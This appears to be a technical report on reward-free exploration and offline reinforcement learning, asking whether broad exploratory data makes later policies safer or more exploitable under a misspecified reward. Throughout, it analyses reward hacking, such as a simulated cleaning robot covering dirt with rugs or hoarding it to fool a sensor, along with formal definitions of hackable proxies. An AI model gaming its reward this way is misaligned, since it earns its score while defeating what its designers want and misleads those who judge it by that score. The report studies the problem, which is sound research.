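# Does Varied Behaviour in Reward-Free Data Help or Hinder Later Goal-Directed Policies?

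## Data collected without a reward, and goals given later

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical score, the reward. Normally a designer chooses the reward before learning starts. In reward-free exploration, the agent first collects experience in an environment without a task, and the designer supplies a reward later, or several different rewards over time. The stored experience may include useful actions, pointless ones, and some that any sensible task reward would have discouraged.

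In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulates a household robot in a room of five by five cells, four of them dirty and another holding a disposal bin. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or lay a rug over the dirt. It carries one load of dirt at a time and empties it at the bin. Osei's robot had a reward from the start. A similar robot could instead spend a week wandering about the room without a reward, vacuuming some of the dirt, covering some and ignoring the rest, before its owner asks for a clean room.

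The standard vocabulary fits this room well. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, what lies on each cell, whether the robot is carrying dirt. An *action* is one of the six things it can do. A *transition* is a single step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. An *episode* is a run of $H$ steps (forty in Osei's room), after which the room returns to its starting condition. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some chance in it. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number attached to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the *value* of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average in an episode:

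$$J(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \;=\; H\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}$, the *visitation distribution*, is the average share of its steps that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) writes value in much the same way, as reward multiplied by visit counts. This form is useful because it separates the visitation distribution, which depends on the policy and how the room responds to it, from the reward, which depends on what the owner wants. The robot can therefore learn how the room works before anyone decides what to ask of it.

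### From stored experience to a policy

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formalised this setting in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. In the exploration phase, the agent chooses a policy for each episode, runs it, and stores the states and actions. In the planning phase, the agent is given a reward function, possibly one designed by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy without further access to the environment. The motive was partly practical, because designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error, and collecting new data after every revision is wasteful. However, an agent that explores without knowing the task has to prepare for every possible task.

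The planning phase is a case of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset without further contact with the environment. Another common reason to learn offline is safety. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that an agent experimenting on real patients or students can hurt them while it is still learning, so it learns from logs of normal operations instead. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes reward-free exploration from the usual offline setting by who puts in the effort to collect the data. A reward-free explorer gathers a broad dataset up front, whereas the usual offline learner has to use whatever another policy happened to record.

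Transitions stored during a reward-free phase carry no reward, so once a goal is chosen, a program computes the new reward for each transition and attaches it. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) call this step relabelling in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. It allows the same week of a robot's wandering to be used first with a reward for cleaning and later with a reward for staying out of the way. Relabelling changes only the rewards, so if the robot laid a rug over dirt, that transition remains in the data. A well-chosen cleaning reward gives it nothing or a penalty, but a badly chosen one can mark it as a success.

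### Which policies the data covers

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Jiang and Xie measure it with a ratio. Write $d^{D}$ for the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. Then the coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi \;=\; \max_{s,a}\; \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

and smaller is better. If a policy spends 4 per cent of its steps emptying dirt into the bin and the data spends 0.04 per cent there, the ratio is at least 100. If the data never shows the bin in use, the ratio is infinite. The error guarantees that Jiang and Xie present grow with the square root of $C_\pi$ divided by the number of samples, so a ratio of 100 calls for a hundred times as much data as a ratio of 1.

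All-policy coverage is demanding because it requires this ratio to stay below some limit for every policy the learner might consider. Osei's room has at most 4,050 states (25 positions, three conditions for each of the four dirty cells, loaded or not) and therefore at most 24,300 state-action pairs. Data spread evenly over those pairs would keep the ratio at or below 24,300, which is manageable. The limit is this low because different paths through the room often lead to the same states. In an environment where every sequence of actions leads somewhere new, with six actions and forty steps, the ratio would reach at least $6^{40}$, a 32-digit number, whatever data one collected. Reward-free exploration still aims for something close to all-policy coverage, excluding states that hardly any policy can reach. Jin and colleagues prove that a suitable explorer can achieve this goal in small finite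 environments.

Single-policy coverage requires only that the data represent one good policy well. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of autonomous driving, where the data usually comes from human drivers and therefore covers their behaviour. Such a dataset is easy to collect and often sufficient, provided that the learned policy stays close to the behaviour in the data.

Keeping the learner from wandering off is the job of *pessimism*. An offline learner estimates the value of each action from the data, and where the data is thin a few lucky results can make a bad action look excellent. An agent that could still act would try the action and find out. An offline learner cannot, so it marks down whatever it has little evidence about. In Che's notation, each estimate becomes

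$$q_{\text{LCB}}(s,a) \;=\; \hat q(s,a)\;-\;\lambda\,U(s,a)$$

that is, estimated value minus an uncertainty penalty. Here $\hat q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the learner expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $U(s,a)$ measures its uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. (The subscript stands for "lower confidence bound".) In small finite problems $U$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the data. Suppose the robot's log holds 400 trips to the bin by one route, with an average score of 0.7, and four trips by another route, with an average of 0.9. With $\lambda = 1$ the penalties are about 0.05 and 0.5, the marked-down scores 0.65 and 0.4, and the robot takes the familiar route.

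A pessimistic learner does not need data that covers every policy. Its guarantee compares the learned policy with any chosen policy, and the possible shortfall depends on how well the data covers that chosen policy. But the penalty depends only on how scarce the relevant data is. If the robot covered dirt thousands of times during its week of wandering, pessimism penalises covering dirt very little, however much the owner would object. Conversely, the penalty can keep a policy away from behaviour that is rare in the data, even when the reward does not.

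### Three things that "diversity" can mean

People call a dataset diverse when it reaches many states, when it tries many actions in each state, or when it contains many whole patterns of behaviour. A dataset can be diverse in one of these senses but not another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a fully random policy covers actions very well, but only in the states it reaches, and a random walk can take an extremely long time to reach distant states. A robot that patrols a whole house by a fixed rule visits many states but records only one action in each.

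"Reward-free" means without a task reward, but most explorers still follow some internal score, and these scores differ. Yarats and colleagues sort explorers into families. Some seek transitions that their own predictive model gets wrong, some try to spread out over the state space, and others learn a set of distinct skills. Roughly, spreading out gives variety of states and learning skills gives variety of patterns. Seeking prediction errors may lead the agent to new places or to new actions in old ones.

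The distinction matters because unwanted behaviour can occur at any of these levels. Osei describes two ways for the robot to hide dirt without disposing of it. It can lay a rug over the dirt, which is a single recognisable action, or it can vacuum the dirt up and carry it around until the episode ends. Each step of the second method looks acceptable, because a robot that cleans properly also vacuums and moves around with a full load, so only the overall pattern is wrong. A learner can also produce a pattern that no stored episode contains, by joining the first half of one episode to the second half of another. The methods that Jiang and Xie analyse need data that covers the relevant state-action pairs, not whole trajectories. Deleting every episode in which the robot hoarded dirt therefore does not necessarily prevent the learner from hoarding it.

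### When the stated goal is wrong

The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants. In the cleaning room, it gives one point for each load of dirt that ends up in the bin. When this reward is hard to measure, designers use a substitute that is easier to measure. Osei's substitute is a sensor that counts the cells where it detects no dirt, but it cannot detect dirt under a rug.

One policy delivers three loads to the bin and leaves the last patch of dirt on the floor, ending with a sensor count of 23 cells (the sensor never counts the bin) and a true reward of 3. Another policy covers all four patches with rugs, ending with a sensor count of 24 and a true reward of 0. The sensor count and the true reward therefore rank the two policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards *hackable* when two such policies exist. More loosely, a reward is *misspecified*, or a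 *proxy*, when it ranks some policies differently from the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses nearly the same test for language models, applied to the model's outputs. *Reward hacking* occurs when a learner scores higher on the misspecified reward while doing worse on the true one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already described a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes.

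*Correlated Proxies* (2024) observes that a learner given the exact negative of the true reward would do terribly, yet few people would call this reward hacking, because nobody could mistake that reward for a reasonable proxy. Calling a pair of rewards hackable means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, this does not tell us whether the policy a learner ends up with does good or harm, let alone catastrophic harm. In offline learning, that depends on the data as well as the reward.

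### What a reward removes from the data

When an agent learns from a task reward while collecting data, actions that score badly become rare, and so do the states they lead to. Yarats and colleagues attribute the limited diversity of most offline datasets to this kind of task-directed collection. Their claim is about variety in general, and it doesn't show that a reward removes *harmful* behaviour in particular. A reward reduces whatever it discourages, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. The sensor reward above, for example, would produce a dataset full of rugs.

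Osei's training schedule allows a rough estimate of how far the thinning goes. The robot starts by acting at random on every step, and the random share falls evenly to 5 per cent by episode 300 of 500. If the reward discourages covering and we assume for simplicity that the robot picks the covering action only at random, its chance of doing so falls from one in six per step to one in 120. Over the full 20,000 steps, it would still pick the action about 1,100 times, with about 1,050 of those in the first 300 episodes. A robot that acted at random throughout, with no reward, would pick it about 3,300 times.

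A reward therefore makes the discouraged behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and most of what remains dates from early in training. Whether it stays in the data depends on what the designer keeps. Osei's learner holds only the latest 10,000 steps in memory, and on the same assumptions about 110 of the 1,100 would be left at the end. Other researchers keep everything. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes "medium-replay" and "full-replay" datasets, which preserve a training run from its random beginnings onwards, and *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately gathers data from poor, middling and expert stretches of training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels everything from the first two-thirds of training as low quality. In these works, "poor" and "low quality"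 refer to performance at the task, which can be low without the discouraged behaviour, as when a robot stands still all day and hides nothing.

The rest of this report tries to answer whether behaviour that a task reward would have discouraged really remains in reward-free data and, if so, whether it makes policies later trained on that data safer or more dangerous, especially when the later goal is stated wrongly. One view is that broad data serves every later goal, including avoiding harm, because the learner has evidence about bad conduct as well as good. A rival view is that broad data mostly gives the policy more ways to exploit a wrong reward, and that a narrower dataset would have kept it close to conduct that was already acceptable. Proponents of safe exploration would limit harm earlier, while the agent is still collecting data.

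## The case that broad data serves every later goal

The case for broad data starts from a theorem by Jin and colleagues. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the data an agent collects by exploring thoroughly is enough to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward specified afterwards, such as a reward for clean floors or a penalty for hiding dirt. Their method also shows what thorough exploration involves.

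### Learning to reach each state in turn

The explorer is given no task, so it creates one for every state $s$ and every step $h$ of the episode, with a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to be in $s$ at step $h$. An existing learning algorithm called EULER runs on this task for $N_0$ episodes and returns the $N_0$ policies it tried. The explorer then changes each policy so that, if it reaches $s$ at step $h$, it chooses at random among all the available actions.

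After doing this for every state and step, the explorer pools all the policies. To build the dataset, it then draws a policy from the pool at random, runs it for an episode, stores the states and actions, and repeats this $N$ times.

Some states are too hard to reach to be worth the effort. Jin and colleagues call a state *$\delta$-significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. In their illustration, even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million attempts, and no policy reaches another at all. With $\delta$ set to one in 100,000, neither state is significant. However, a state that an aimless agent hardly ever finds can still be significant if another policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$.

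For every significant state, the data satisfies

$$\max_{\pi,a}\;\frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\;\le\;2SAH$$

Here $P_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the same probability for an episode in the dataset. $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps. The left-hand side is the earlier coverage ratio, measured separately at each step. The upper bound holds for all policies simultaneously.

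The ceiling comes from how the explorer draws its policies. With probability $1/(SH)$, it draws one trained to reach this state at this step. On average, those policies reach the state at least half as often as the best possible policy would. Once there, they take each action with probability $1/A$. Multiplying $1/(SH)$, $1/2$ and $1/A$ gives $1/(2SAH)$.

In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, $2SAH$ is 8,000. If some policy reaches a state-action pair at step 6 in half of its episodes, that pair makes up at least 1/16,000 of the data at step 6. In a dataset of 1.6 million episodes, the pair would appear at that step about a hundred times or more.

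### Assembling behaviour from separate transitions

In the planning phase, the learner counts. Let $N_h(s,a)$ be the number of times the data shows action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $N_h(s,a,s')$ the number of times state $s'$ came next. The estimated probability of moving to $s'$ is

$$\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\;=\;\frac{N_h(s,a,s')}{N_h(s,a)}$$

These estimates make up a model of the environment. The learner adds the newly chosen reward to this model and uses any standard planning method to find a policy that does well in it.

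The planner doesn't need a single episode that shows the whole policy. Suppose in one stored episode the cleaning robot vacuums up dirt, passes the door with a full load and goes on to the bin. In another, it passes the door at the same step, also with a full load, and turns away. The planner can join the start of the first episode to the end of the second at the door, which gives a policy that picks up dirt and doesn't deliver it. This is valid because the state includes everything that affects what happens next, so how the robot reached the door doesn't matter.

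This greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The example with 4 actions and 10 steps has about a million possible action sequences ($4^{10}$), but only 4,000 combinations of state, action and step. The explorer needs good records only of the combinations that some policy has a real chance of reaching.

Jin and colleagues show that with enough data the model is accurate in a strong sense. For every reward $r$ and every policy $\pi$ at the same time, the value computed in the model, $\hat J(\pi;r)$, differs from the true value $J(\pi;r)$ by at most $\epsilon$. The guarantee for the learned policy $\hat\pi$ follows by comparing it with the best policy $\pi^\star$:

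$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;=\;\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;3\epsilon$$

The outer brackets are errors in the model, each at most $\epsilon$. The middle bracket is at most $\epsilon$ because the planner found a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in the model.

For anyone worried about harm, the accuracy of the model matters more than the guarantee about the best policy. An owner who can write down what counts as harm can treat it as another reward and use the same data to compute how much harm any proposed policy would cause. Data from a robot that only cleaned properly would not support that calculation for a robot that lays rugs.

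### The price of an unknown goal

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method needs at most this many episodes of exploration:

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\;+\;\frac{S^4AH^7}{\epsilon}$$

The first term is the number of episodes needed to build the dataset, and the second is the number needed to learn to reach the states. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. When the learner knows the reward in advance, about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ are enough, so exploring without a reward takes about $S$ times as many episodes. In the environment with 100 states, with $\epsilon=0.2$ and a maximum total reward of 10 per episode, that is roughly 100 million episodes without the reward and 1 million with it.

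Intuitively, the extra factor arises because a learner that doesn't know the reward must estimate the probability of every possible next state, since any of them might later turn out to be the valuable one. A learner that knows the reward needs only one number for each action in each state, the average value of its consequences. The proof of the lower bound uses a state from which each action leads to many final states with nearly equal probability. Errors in different probabilities matter under different later rewards, so the explorer must estimate all of them accurately. The proof then places many such states at the end of a branching tree, and the explorer must repeat the estimation at each one.

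Steier treats the extra factor as additional data that a designer collects once and can use for many tasks. Going by the leading terms alone, exploring once without a reward would take no more data than exploring separately for each reward once there are about $S$ different rewards, or a hundred in the example. Jin and colleagues leave open whether preparing for a short list of rewards, fixed in advance but hidden from the explorer, would take less data.

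These formulas show how the amount of data needed grows, but they aren't practical estimates of how much to collect. Jin and colleagues describe the second term of the upper bound as lower-order, which is correct as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. But with 100 states, 10 steps and $\epsilon=0.2$, the second term is about 200,000 times the first, and the method would need far too much data to use in a house.

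### Why discouraged behaviour stays, and what can go missing

In this setting, the data has to include behaviour that a task reward would have discouraged, because the method must work for every later reward, including one chosen by an adversary. If the explorer left out an action that a policy could easily take, the adversary could reward only that action, and the planner would have no data on it.

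Jin and colleagues' explorer practises such behaviour as well as keeping it. In the cleaning room, 25 states have all four patches of dirt under rugs, one state for each position of the robot. The explorer trains policies to reach each of these states at each of the forty steps, just as it does for the states in which the room is clean. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but a real robot would have to cover the dirt repeatedly.

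The theorem holds even if states below the threshold of significance are missing from the data. Jin and colleagues set this threshold at $\delta=\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, which is one in 100,000 in the running example. There are at most 1,000 combinations of state and step, so any policy reaches a missing one with a probability of at most 1 per cent. From there it can gain or lose at most 10, so the total effect is at most 0.1, half the permitted error.

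This reasoning depends on every reward lying between 0 and 1. Suppose one of the missing states is a fire, which the owner would count as a loss of a million points. A policy that starts a fire once in 100,000 episodes loses 10 points per episode on average, as much as a perfect policy could earn. The planner cannot account for this, because the data may contain no fires. Dividing all the rewards by a million would bring them back into range, but $\epsilon$ would have to shrink by the same factor, and the first term of the bound would grow by a factor of a trillion.

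The gap is limited to states that no policy can reach with any real probability, so a bad reward cannot lead a learner to them either. A fire that the robot could start on purpose is significant, so the data has to include it. The data can miss freak accidents, but these become a concern mainly when many robots run for a long time. If 100,000 robots each ran one episode a day, an accident with a one-in-100,000 chance per episode could happen about once a day.

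### Environments with too many states to count

A real house has far too many states for any method that visits them one by one. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) therefore describe each state-action pair by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$. They assume that the reward and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of these features. Then about $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find a near-optimal policy for any such reward, however many states there are.

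Their explorer doesn't aim at one state after another. It follows a bonus for uncertainty:

$$u_h(s,a)\;=\;\min\Big\{\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Big\}$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ summarises the features the explorer has met so far at step $h$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. If every state-action pair had its own feature, the square root would reduce to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that pair. The bonus is then much the same quantity as the penalty a pessimistic learner subtracts, except that the explorer seeks it out. After enough episodes, even a policy designed to seek out as much uncertainty as possible finds little, and the data can be used for any reward of the assumed form.

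The theorem applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of the features, and this restriction affects the claim about harm. An owner's penalty for hidden dirt qualifies only if the features distinguish a covered cell from a clean one.

The result no longer holds when Wang and colleagues assume only that the value of the best policy is a weighted sum of the features and let the transitions take any form. They construct a tree-shaped environment with episodes of $H$ steps, in which exactly one of $2^{H-2}$ state-action pairs near the end leads to a special state. With forty steps, that is one pair in about 275 billion. An explorer without a reward to guide it will almost certainly miss this pair, and it cannot know which action to take in the special state without having been there. They prove that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even though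 the environment is deterministic. Earlier work had already found a method for such deterministic environments that needs only polynomially many samples when the reward is known from the start.

Whether broad data can serve every later goal therefore depends on structure that someone has to supply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that suitable features may be hard to construct. Steier warns that applying the linear guarantees to arbitrary neural network features can give misleading confidence, and recommends testing on held-out data whether prediction errors grow with episode length.

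### Exploratory data in simulated bodies

Experiments have tested the idea with neural networks, though without guarantees. The best known is ExORL, a framework based on relabelling that Yarats and colleagues built in 2022. They used the DeepMind control suite, a standard set of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, along with a simulated robot arm called Jaco. They collected data with nine methods that explored without a task reward, one of which acted at random. Each method gathered a million transitions, or 1,000 episodes, except in experiments on the amount of data. They then relabelled the data for each task and trained five offline learners on it.

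The learners differed in how closely they stuck to the data. One copied the recorded actions, and another copied only those it estimated were better than average. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowered its value estimates for actions outside the data, and TD3+BC added a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Plain TD3 had no such safeguard because its designers intended it for agents that keep acting in their environment and can correct their mistakes.

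In their headline result, Yarats and colleagues compared exploratory data from the walker with the full training record of a walker agent that had learned to stand. They trained TD3 on each dataset for standing, walking, running and flipping, and the exploratory data gave scores 106 per cent higher on average. The comparison somewhat favours exploratory data, because records of learning to stand contain little about flipping, and because TD3 was the learner that benefited most from exploratory data, while TD3+BC did better on task-directed data. Still, one dataset collected without any task was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, and to make moderate progress on running.

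Surprisingly, plain TD3 usually beat the specialised offline methods on exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data lets a learner combine parts of different episodes more freely and leaves fewer gaps where it has to guess. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that copying the recorded actions failed on exploratory data. The explorers weren't trying to walk, so a learner has to select and recombine their actions to walk well. If it is kept close to their average behaviour, it will also move aimlessly.

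When Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory and task-directed data in a dataset fixed at a million transitions, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks with 25 per cent exploratory data as with 100 per cent. Adding an exploration bonus to the task reward during collection worked less reliably. Data collected this way while an agent learned to stand was useful for walking. But data from a simulated cheetah learning to run forwards was of little use for running backwards, probably because the two gaits pass through very different states.

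Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) ran a similar study, called Explore2Offline, at about the same time in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They focused on curiosity-driven explorers and tested the data on fourteen tasks, using up to five million transitions. On most tasks, a policy trained on the best explorer's data scored close to one trained on data from an agent that knew the task. On the ball-in-cup task, for example, the two policies scored 978 and 986. But the best explorer was chosen separately for each task after the results were in, and a designer who doesn't know the task can't make that choice in advance.

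The walker was the exception, as even the best explorer's data gave a score of only 456 for walking, against 980 from the agent that knew the task. Yarats and colleagues had nearly solved the same task with a fifth as much data. The learner is a likely reason for the difference, since Lambert and colleagues used the method that copies better-than-average actions, which TD3 had outperformed in ExORL. They say that the limits of their learner still need to be separated from the quality of the data. Given both studies, it is hard to call a dataset broad enough without specifying which learning method will be used on it.

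Lambert and colleagues also tested how useful data remains when the task changes. They moved the goal progressively further from the one an ordinary agent had trained on. That agent's data was best for its original goal, but even a slight shift could make it less useful than data collected without a task. The results varied considerably between tasks, and they support exploratory data less strongly than ExORL's results do.

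Both studies measured success only by task scores. Neither counted harmful transitions in the data or checked what the trained policies did besides the task. They therefore support the claim that broad data is useful for many goals, but they did not test whether it is safe.

### What exploration bonuses favour

On the task of reaching for a target with ExORL's Jaco robot arm, data from random actions unexpectedly beat data from all eight of the more sophisticated explorers. According to Yarats and colleagues, those explorers had over-explored. They pushed the arm outside its workspace, where the task offers little reward, whereas random actions kept the hand near its starting point. This is a clear experimental case of reward-free data retaining behaviour that a task reward would have discouraged. Here that behaviour wasted data but showed no sign of danger. The cheetah's running task had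 the opposite problem, as the explorers' data probably contained too little of the fast running that earns a high reward.

The internal score that an explorer follows shapes the data it collects. One of the simplest curiosity bonuses, which Lambert and colleagues include in their comparison, is the error of a model that predicts the next state:

$$r^{\text{int}}\;=\;\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

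Here $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted state and $s_{t+1}$ the one that followed. The bonus is larger when the model's prediction is worse, so it shrinks as the model improves. A cleaning robot that followed it would act without regard to whether its owner minded. It would probably soon stop covering dirt with rugs, because a rug stays where it is put and the result is easy to predict. It would keep knocking over vases for longer, because the pieces land differently each time.

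Lambert and colleagues find that, averaged over their tasks, data from random actions worked almost as well as data from curious exploration. They attribute this to curious agents exploring without regard for what useful tasks tend to have in common. But the average hides large differences. In a version of the ball-and-cup task with a harder start and a rarer reward, policies trained on random data scored 0, while those trained on the best explorer's data scored 965.

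Other exploration bonuses fail in ways a designer might not expect. In *On the importance of data collection for training general goal-reaching policies*, Jacq, Orsini and colleagues (2022) tested several exploration methods in a simulated maze with two narrow corridors. A random walk did not even cover the first room. A method that rewards unfamiliar states and another that tries to spread out evenly both got stuck at the first corridor, so their data contained nothing from the far room.

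Jacq and colleagues' own method, ChronoGEM, covered the whole maze almost evenly. It starts from many states, tries several random actions from each, and estimates how densely the resulting states are packed in each region. It then keeps a sample of these states, with each state's chance of being kept inversely proportional to the density around it, and repeats the process step by step. The method needs a simulator that can return to any stored state, which a physical robot cannot do. ChronoGEM comes closer than the other methods to what Jin and colleagues' theorem requires.

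Jacq and colleagues then used the states each explorer had found as goals for training a policy to reach any pose on command. The policy could practise in the simulator, so this was not offline learning, but it does test the value of broad data. Policies trained on ChronoGEM's goals could reach a much more diverse set of poses than policies trained on the other explorers' goals. Jacq and colleagues conclude that both the amount of data and its quality are essential, and by quality they mainly mean even coverage. To get even coverage, they had also switched off the rules that normally end an episode when the body falls over. An even sample of reachable poses includes lying on the ground, which a reward for walking would discourage.

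Using more explorers doesn't necessarily make the data more varied. Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments*, consider a fleet of robots that collects data for long periods without retraining. If each robot independently looks for the most informative place, they all go to the same one and collect similar data. Their method, CASCADE, numbers the explorers, trains them in parallel, and rewards each for ending up somewhere that the lower-numbered ones do not. The fleet's data is used to train a model of the environment, and a policy for a new reward then learns entirely from transitions that the model generates. This is another way to assemble behaviour that nobody recorded. Xu and colleagues report that CASCADE produced capable policies for new tasks in four families of simulated environments.

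The theorem holds for an explorer that visits everything it can reach. Most practical explorers don't, and what they miss depends on their exploration bonus. Their data is likely to include discouraged behaviour that is novel or hard to predict, but if the behaviour is dull or lies behind a narrow corridor, it may be as rare as in data collected for a task.

### Broad against narrow data in factory scheduling

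More recent evidence comes from another field, job-shop scheduling, in which a factory must assign the operations of many jobs to machines and finish as early as possible. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) built datasets for 500 small factories in several ways. One used simple dispatching rules, such as giving priority to the shortest operation. Another used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules over many generations. A third combined the two, and the last assigned operations at random.

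Their own learner did best when trained on the random data. Its schedules were then 10.7 per cent longer than the best known ones, compared with 13.1 per cent when it trained on the genetic algorithm's far better schedules. Even the best schedules in the random data were 28 per cent longer than the best known, so the learner improved greatly on all the examples in that dataset. The random dataset contained 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as the one from dispatching rules. Across all the datasets in the analysis, this count correlated strongly with the learner's results (a rank correlation of 0.95 in magnitude), while the average quality of the recorded schedules hardly correlated with them at all.

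Unlike plain TD3, this learner is pessimistic. It uses the same conservative method that lagged on ExORL's exploratory data, so pessimism and broad data can work well together. According to van Remmerden and colleagues, bad examples help because a pessimistic learner trained on narrow data cannot tell whether an unseen action is bad or just unfamiliar. Random data includes the results of bad decisions, so the learner can reject those decisions on evidence and be cautious only about what is truly unknown. Proponents of broad data make the same argument about harm, although the worst outcome in these factories is a late delivery.

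Scheduling is unusually favourable to random data, which is normally the weakest kind on the standard benchmarks for offline learning. Van Remmerden and colleagues point to two reasons. Every schedule has the same number of steps, so a random one gets as far as an expert one, whereas a random player of a video game loses early and never sees the later levels. The reward also matches the true goal exactly, because the penalty for each step is the time it adds to the schedule.

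They tested this by removing the features one at a time. In one version, every step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode early. Another used a cruder reward, which subtracted 1 point for any step that lengthened the schedule, whether by a minute or an hour. In a third, the learner received its whole reward at the end. The table gives the average excess length of the learned schedules in per cent, so lower is better.

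| Training data | Exact reward | Episodes cut short | Cruder reward | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 11.9 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.9 | 38.0 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| Both together | 11.9 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| Random | 11.6 | 39.1 | 20.5 | 13.7 |

The random data drops from first place to last in every altered version, though only narrowly in the final column. The differences are small compared with the variation between the four training runs per setting. Under the cruder reward, the standard deviations range from about 2 to 5 percentage points. The ranking is therefore tentative, but it agrees with what van Remmerden and colleagues predicted. A learner that freely recombines transitions relies on the reward to tell good ones from bad. When the reward does this poorly, data from competent schedulers partly makes up for it, but random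 data cannot.

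## The case that broad data gives a wrong reward more to exploit

In the factory experiments, random data fell from first place to last once the reward became less exact. People who distrust broad data expect this to happen in general. A wrong reward does damage only through policies that the learner can find, and a sufficiently pessimistic offline learner finds only policies that stay within its data. If nearly all the behaviour in that data is acceptable, a wrong reward can do little damage. Broad data weakens this protection because it includes more unacceptable behaviour that a wrong reward may favour.

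### Why the set of policies matters

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if it ranks two policies in the set in the opposite order from the true reward. Adding policies to the set can therefore create such a pair but never remove one. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives one point for each clean room, while the proxy counts only the attic. Suppose the robot has just three policies: clean nothing, clean the attic, or clean the attic and the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1, and the true reward 0, 1 and 2, so no two policies are ranked in opposite order. If we add a policy that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, the proxy ranks it below cleaning the attic alone (0 against 1), but the true reward ranks it above (2 against 1). The proxy is now hackable, even though neither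 reward has changed.

Skalse and colleagues prove that disagreement between a proxy and the true reward is almost unavoidable on large sets of policies. Their theorem covers any set that contains some policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of visit counts. If two rewards weight the visits differently, some small change in behaviour usually raises one total and lowers the other, and the set includes the policies that result from such changes. Considering only policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains some policy together with all small adjustments to it.

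When the list of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on a single line. Skalse and colleagues also consider proxies that differ from the true reward only in treating some unequal policies as equal. They find more room for such a proxy when the policies differ less in the states and actions they visit.

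A hackable proxy will not necessarily do harm. In the house above, the added policy earns nothing from the proxy, so a robot that maximises the proxy would never choose it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, which a learner is unlikely to come across. *Correlated Proxies* also rejects the definition as too restrictive, because it rules out practically every proxy other than a rescaled copy of the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem by applying the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best for its repaired proxy. Unhackability is far easier to prove for two policies, and it still rules out the case that matters most in practice, where the new policy beats the reference policy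 on the proxy but does worse on the true reward.

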